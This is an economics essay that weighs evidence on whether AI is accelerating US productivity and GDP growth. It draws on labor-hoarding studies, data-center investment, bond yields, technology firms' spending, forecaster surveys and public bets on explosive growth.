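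Luck argues that firms had hoarded labor, keeping more workers in 2020 and 2021 than they needed because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. Suppose a firm has 104 employees but needs only 100. If four leave over three years and the firm doesn't replace them, its output per worker grows by about 1.3 percent a year. Nobody works any better, and the growth ends once the surplus is gone.

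To test this, Luck compared industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labor through 2021 slowed their growth in hours worked the most from 2022 on. He then tried six measures of how exposed an industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries would cut back on labor or where productivity would accelerate. Labor hoarding remained a strong predictor when he included it in the same regression as each AI measure.

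This is good evidence that AI did not cause most of the acceleration after 2022. But the detailed industry data end in 2024, more than a year before GPT-5.3-Codex, so they don't cover any effect coding agents have had since. Luck accepts that individual firms may be seeing benefits too small to show up in industry-level data.

His comparison with the 1990s is less convincing. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, against a norm of 3 percent, and productivity growth rose too. This time output has not accelerated, which he thinks looks more like the aftermath of the 2009 recession. But the labor supply is also growing slowly today. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says that slow labor force growth is one reason total hours are growing more slowly than in earlier years. If this slows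 growth in hours by 1.3 percentage points, productivity growth has to rise by the same amount just to keep output growing at its old rate, so a real technology boom could leave output growth unchanged.

Luck's growth accounting has a similar weakness. He finds that the slowdown in labor can explain the whole rise in total factor productivity. But in ordinary growth accounting, producing the same output with less labor counts as a rise in total factor productivity. The slowdown explains the rise away only if the missing hours had contributed little to output, so his argument depends on the industry evidence for labor hoarding.

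Luck also cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that tries to remove the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. On this measure, total factor productivity grew by 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Such low growth in total factor productivity would be hard to reconcile with a technology boom. But the figure is suspiciously low, since total factor productivity has grown by about 1.5 percent a year over the long run, and few people believe that technological progress nearly stopped in 2025. The adjustment is also an estimate, and its results for a single year are noisy.

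If Luck is right, productivity growth should fade as firms run out of surplus workers. Growth over the previous four quarters did fall, from 2.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.1 percent in the third, but over that period two exceptionally strong quarters from the middle of 2025 dropped out of the calculation. The September figures for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, also showed productivity still growing by 3.1 percent.

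Labor's share of income should fall when machines take over tasks, so a decline is another possible sign of automation. In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8 percent of business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Rising prices explain the latest drop better than automation does. Over the preceding year, the price of output rose by 5 percent while labor costs per unit rose by 1.4 percent, which would have sharply reduced workers' share even without automation.

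This argument matters for the federal budget. According to Luck, the Congressional Budget Office first included a boost from AI in its baseline in February 2026. He estimates that federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected if the entire productivity gain from slower labor growth proved temporary.

### Data centers and demand

A data center adds to GDP while a company is building it, even if the AI that later runs there turns out to be useless. AI can therefore raise GDP growth even if no link after the first holds. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the size of this effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, to simulate what would have happened without the construction boom.

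Investment in data centers and the equipment inside them had reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman counted only the part above the 2015–2022 trend, which was 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that three quarters of this extra investment was imported. Since imports don't count as American production, GDP was only about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the extra investment.

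The boom in AI stocks raised GDP more than the construction itself, because people whose shares have gained value spend more. Furman estimated that the two effects together raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Since the construction boom began in the middle of 2024, this added a little over a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth. The effect on productivity was smaller, because some of the extra output came from additional people at work.

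| Simulated effect by the third quarter of 2026 | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers alone | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centers and stock gains | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

The effects are small partly because the boom displaced other activity. The economy was already near full employment, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target. In the simulation, the Federal Reserve responds to additional demand by raising interest rates, which discourages home building and other investment that depends on credit. The actual data fit this. Private investment other than data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on nonresidential construction, apart from data centers and power, fell 13 percent in a year.

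If the construction boom and the stock gains both ended, the FRB/US model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That would be unpleasant but far from a recession. Furman warns that FRB/US is only one model, and the trade data suggest the imported share may be even higher than he assumed.

The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, so its results are not evidence that such gains are absent. Furman believes these gains have begun, but calls the signs debatable and "not large". His estimate helps interpret the strong growth in the third quarter of 2026, some of which came from AI investment. That growth is little evidence of whether AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

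### Delay or absence

Supporters of the Boom Loop can answer figures like these with the productivity J-curve, in which the costs of reorganizing around a new technology come before the benefits.

If a company with 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, its annual output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million until they finish, and measured productivity falls 5 percent. The five are doing something valuable, but the national accounts mostly do not count new procedures and better training as investment. When the five return to ordinary work, the company produces 15 percent more than it did originally, or $11.5 million a year. Measured productivity rises 21 percent from its low point, so the statistics overstate the company's progress after first understating it.

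If one firm in ten does this at the same time, national productivity dips by 0.5 percent, spread over the length of the redesign, and the eventual gain is 1.5 percent. The dip would be smaller than several of the revisions above. At the adoption level Pethokoukis cited in February, fewer than one in five establishments, a J-curve would be nearly invisible in national data even if every adopter went through one.

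This makes the theory convenient, since it can explain poor figures as a delay and good ones as the end of the delay. The San Francisco estimate of 0.07 percent suits Luck's argument, but it is also what one would see if many firms were busy reorganizing. National totals can't settle the matter, and the useful comparisons are between firms:

- If the gains are only delayed, firms that adopted AI early should pull ahead of similar firms that did not, and the gap should widen with the time since adoption. Adopters should also be spending heavily on retraining and redesign before their output rises.
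- If the gains are absent, early adopters should still look like their competitors after several years, however much their employees use the tools.

According to Brynjolfsson, many businesses still use AI in minimal ways, but he has found a small group of "power users" who are automating whole processes and finish in hours what used to take weeks. This shows that large gains are possible for some tasks, but not that these firms sell more per hour of work, which is what productivity statistics record.

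Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to, but the national accounts record what customers pay for software, adjusted for changes in price and quality. More code raises measured output if it becomes a product that more people buy, or an improvement that price statisticians detect. If the code waits for review or goes into features that nobody wanted, output stays the same. Productivity could still rise if the employer needs fewer programmers, because the same output would take fewer hours. If the programmers stay and take on less urgent work, measured productivity may not change.

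A long delay would not be unusual. Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, and American productivity growth did not speed up until the mid-1990s. But plenty of disappointing technologies have also failed to appear in the productivity data, so the history of computers shows only that a delay is plausible. Each additional year in which heavy users of AI do no better than other firms should count as evidence against the J-curve.

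### What would count as a break from trend

American productivity growth last clearly sped up during the boom of 1995–2004, when output per hour grew about 3 percent a year, up from about 1.5 percent. By the end, an hour of work produced about 14 percent more than it would have at the old growth rate.

The recent rise in annual productivity growth from 1.3 to 2.4 percent, sustained for almost four years, makes an hour of work about 4 percent more productive than it would otherwise be. That is just under a third of the gain from the 1990s boom, and some of the recent gain probably came from firms releasing hoarded labor.

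Four years is also a short time in which to recognize a modest change. Suppose that growth in a typical year differs from its average by 1.3 points, for reasons such as recessions and errors in the data. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.3/√n. For a rise of d points to be twice as large as that error, it has to last

n = (2 × 1.3 / d)² years.

| Rise in annual productivity growth | Years before it stands out |
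|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 27 |
| 1 point | 7 |
| 1.5 points | 3 |
| 3 points | 1 |

These times are too short, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. But they explain why Brynjolfsson and Slok could look at the same data and disagree. A rise of about 1 point takes seven years to stand out, and fewer than four have passed. Explosive growth would be obvious almost at once, so the lack of an obvious change is already strong evidence that it has not begun.

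The boom of 1995–2004 stood out clearly from the noise, but it did not change the 2 percent trend, because strong growth in those years made up for weak growth before and after. An AI boom would have to be larger or last longer than that one to count as a departure from the trend.

If working hours and the rest of the economy did not change, business productivity would have to grow by about 3.4 percent a year for GDP per person to grow by 3 percent instead of 2. It has grown that fast in several recent quarters, but not over the full year in either 2024 or 2025. If the current upswing began in 2023, growth at that pace would have to continue past the end of 2031 to outlast the boom of the 1990s. To double the trend to 4 percent per person, business productivity would have to grow by about 4.7 percent a year, and a few years at that rate would be hard to explain as hoarding, revisions or luck.

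## What investors and forecasters expect

In a recent survey, the typical economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. After subtracting population growth, that leaves output per person close to its old trend. Several prominent people at AI companies expect 10 percent or more. Bond prices, corporate investment and wagers are a useful check on these opinions because people lose money on them by being wrong. This evidence shows that investors don't assume explosive growth will happen, but it can't rule out a substantial chance of it.

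### Interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and some would like to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer more, so long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test whether investors expect AI to transform the world. A simple version of the theory is

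real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + d

- ρ (rho) is impatience, the preference for having things sooner.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- d is the expected chance per year of a catastrophe that would make savings useless.

If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and d is zero, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies a real rate of 31 percent. Real rates never exceeded 5 percent in the data Chow and colleagues examined.

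The US government sells bonds, called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure the real interest rate directly. The 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6 percent. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the 30-year TIPS yield was 2.7 percent by May 2026. Investors who were sure of 30 percent growth within a few years would demand a far higher yield.

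Low rates are much weaker evidence against a modest chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that, within 30 years, the world will become so rich that a bond's payment is worth almost nothing to its owner, or that nobody will be alive to collect it. They would pay about 20 percent less for a bond that pays out in 30 years, which would raise its annual yield by only 0.75 percentage points. By the same math, the whole rise in real rates from 1.6 to 2.7 percent would correspond to a 28 percent chance. Government borrowing and central bank policy also move real rates, so AI may have had little to do with the rise.

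To isolate AI's effect on yields, Andrews and Farboodi, in the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured how yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a new model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. This pattern broadly held when they dropped up to three releases or controlled for other economic news.

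By the simple theory, good news about AI therefore made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, if γ is 2, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If all 30 effects had lasted, they would have lowered yields by almost 3 points. Yet the 30-year real rate rose by 1.1 points between the end of 2022 and May 2026. Either other forces pushed the rate up by about 4 points, or most of the declines faded after the weeks the study covers.

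*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also treats the fall in yields as a puzzle. Andrews and Farboodi report that, in that study, yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The effect on yields may therefore depend on who receives the gains from AI. If AI mainly enriches wealthy households that save much of their income, they will buy more bonds and push yields down even though the economy is growing faster.

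Another explanation for falling yields is that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that falling yields therefore don't necessarily mean lower growth expectations. Wachter and Wachter estimate that 2 extra percentage points of growth would shrink the debt-to-GDP ratio by roughly 45 percent over 30 years, and that the lower risk of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in rates.

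Uncertainty about whether a boom will come can also keep rates low, because safe bonds insure investors against it not arriving. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth reaches about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point if investors are moderately cautious. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* likewise argues that precautionary saving may lower real rates even if AI raises long-run growth. Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty played little role around AI model releases, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

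The theory has some support outside AI. Andrews and Farboodi cite later work by Chow and colleagues, which found that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher medium-term real interest rates. But if good news about AI can lower yields for reasons unrelated to expected growth, low yields don't show that investors have rejected the Boom Loop.

### What technology companies' spending implies

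Five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $755 billion in 2026, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts. They estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, a year for which none of the companies had issued a formal forecast. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive the AI sector must become for this investment to break even.

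In their model, companies want an amount of capital proportional to the sector's productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor of x, the companies expand their capital by the same factor. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of this capital wears out each year. In 2022, $155 billion of investment would then have been just enough to maintain $620 billion of capital. Total investment over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so

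620 × (x − 1) + 0.25 × 620 + 3 × 0.25 × 620x = 2,452.

The first term is the investment needed for the expansion. The second is the investment needed to replace a year's wear on the old capital, and the third is the same for three years' wear on the larger stock. Solving for x gives about 2.7. The figure for 2027 is uncertain, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. If investment that year only matched 2026, x would still be 2.4.

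The AI sector produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Daron Acemoglu starts from the tasks that AI can do and estimates that it will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years.

Wachter and Wachter then add a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and the same chance in 2030. One more boom would raise the gain in GDP to 20 percent, and two would raise it to 58 percent. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, not because the investment data imply it, and it gives a 75 percent chance of at least one more boom. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* treats the two higher figures as unlikely extremes and the 5 percent gain as the most useful estimate. That seems right, because only the 5 percent estimate follows from the spending.

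Even the lower estimate assumes that the companies are right about their prospects. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms spent heavily on fiber-optic cable for demand that did not arrive in time. The AI companies may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win the same customers. Wachter and Wachter also calculate the required jump in productivity for each company separately. It ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, and it is unlikely that all five will get the jump they need.

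However, the model holds output outside the AI sector constant, so it leaves out the benefits that customers keep and any inventions AI makes possible in other industries. The spending is therefore good evidence that executives expect a large and profitable AI sector, but it provides little evidence about the third link of the Boom Loop.

The 7 percent long-run growth rate is inferred from stock prices. With a dividend yield of about 1 percent and a required return of about 8 percent, dividends have to grow by 7 percent a year to justify share prices. But many companies also return cash by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits, so 7 percent is probably too high an estimate for the economy's growth.

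### Experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute survey that Pethokoukis cited in May gives the best picture of expert opinion. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average to answer the questions. The organizers paid them for their time and gave prizes for well-argued answers, but not for accuracy. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey.

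The median forecast for GDP growth around 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent in every group. Government and private forecasters typically expected about 2.0 percent over the medium run, so the participants expected AI or something else to raise growth. For 2050, the median forecast was still 2.5 percent among the economists and was 3 percent among the AI experts.

Karger and colleagues also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance. They finished answering in February 2026, before most of the year's advances in mathematics, and might think it more likely now. But a higher chance would hardly change their growth forecast, because even in the rapid scenario the median economist expected growth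 of only 3.3 percent around 2030 and 3.5 percent around 2050.

The first number is easy to defend, since the scenario describes what AI could do and firms would need time to adopt it. The second looks low, because by 2050 firms would have had 20 years to use machines that could do most human work as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists were not very sure of it themselves, as their median 90th-percentile forecast of 7 percent for 2050 shows. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive.

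Anthropic's three economic scenarios show how much depends on this step from capabilities to growth. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI affects 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. Annual GDP growth reaches 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, and GDP is 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so 15.4 percent growth is not Anthropic's forecast.

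Very little of this growth comes from new ideas. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Output rises because AI takes over work and companies increase their capital by more than half. The model omits some of the feedback between research and automation that produces a singularity within six years in the network model of research sectors. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress, while some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Anthropic writes that this scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI.

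Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they entered the answers into their model, the median answers produced an economy close to the substantial scenario, with growth of around 5 percent. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer for 2030 was 2.4 percent. The surveys reached different people at different times, but the gap suggests that many people expect impressive AI without expecting it to change the growth rate much.

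### Predictions from AI companies

Besides Dario Amodei's prediction of 10 to 15 percent growth a year, Moll and Imas cite two higher ones. "Situational Awareness," a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, said growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, a remark Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but three doublings over the decade would require only 23 percent a year. Musk predicted in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which implies growth of 12 to 15 percent a year.

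People at AI companies know more than most economists about what the next models can do, but they have no such advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals or construction firms will use them. Moll and Imas suspect that these insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, and perhaps believe what suits them. The famous predictions may also not represent the industry. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI company employees and policy specialists together had a median forecast of 5.3 percent for 2050 in the rapid scenario, far below Amodei's figure, though the group was small.

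Asterisk describes a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham that divides such forecasts between AI insiders and economists. Some forecasts fall between the two camps. Gad Levanon, for example, expects GDP to grow by 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

The table gives total GDP growth, which is about half a percentage point higher than growth in GDP per person. Wachter and Wachter calculate only AI's contribution, so their rows also include an assumed 2 percent of ordinary growth.

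| Who | GDP growth per year | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 2030 | Limited use of AI |
| Economists in the survey | 2.5% | 2030 and 2050 | None |
| Wachter and Wachter | about 2.8% | 2024–2030 | No further boom |
| Economists in the survey | 3.3%, then 3.5% | 2030, then 2050 | Rapid AI progress |
| Levanon | 3–4% | Through 2031 | No recession |
| AI experts in the survey | 3.7%, then 5.3% | 2030, then 2050 | Rapid AI progress |
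| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | Baseline, not a forecast |
| Wachter and Wachter | about 4.6% | 2024–2030 | One further boom |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | 2030 | Wider use of AI |
| Wachter and Wachter | about 8.8% | 2024–2030 | Two further booms |
| Amodei | 10–15% | No date given | Described as possible |
| Musk | 12–15% | To 2031 or 2032 | "Probably" |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work |
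| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | Decade from 2024 | Described as possible |
| Douglas | 23–100%, depending on the reading | 2030s | None |

### The 15 percent wager

Moll's bet with MacAskill is part of a larger wager that five people agreed to on X in August 2026. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, all five bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Output per person grew by about 1.7 percent over the latest year, so it would have to grow almost nine times as fast to meet the condition.

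| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

To prevent disputes, the bettors agreed to use official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, adjust the payments for inflation, and count only humans in the population, even if the government someday counts AI systems. The fast-growth side wins as soon as the bureau publishes a qualifying quarter. If the figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' honor.

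The threshold is high even for optimists. Anthropic's extreme scenario would just meet it, but steady growth at the rate Musk predicts would narrowly miss it. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that he would side with Moll, though he thinks both sides are sincere.

The wager may have grown since August. In November, EconoTimes cited the economist Arnold Kling as saying that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson the other. By that account, Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, double his original stakes, which would fit a second bet of the same size.

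An earlier bet had the same four-to-one odds but concerned a more distant and more extreme event. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes Matthew Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would rise at least 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. They set the stakes in shares of a stock index fund so that the payment would grow with the market.

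The 20 percent chance implied by these odds assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. But as in the interest-rate test, money matters less to people in a world that has suddenly become rich. If explosive growth made a dollar worth half as much to both sides, the bet would be fair at a one-in-three chance of such growth. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need the money more in that world, so his break-even probability could be lower.
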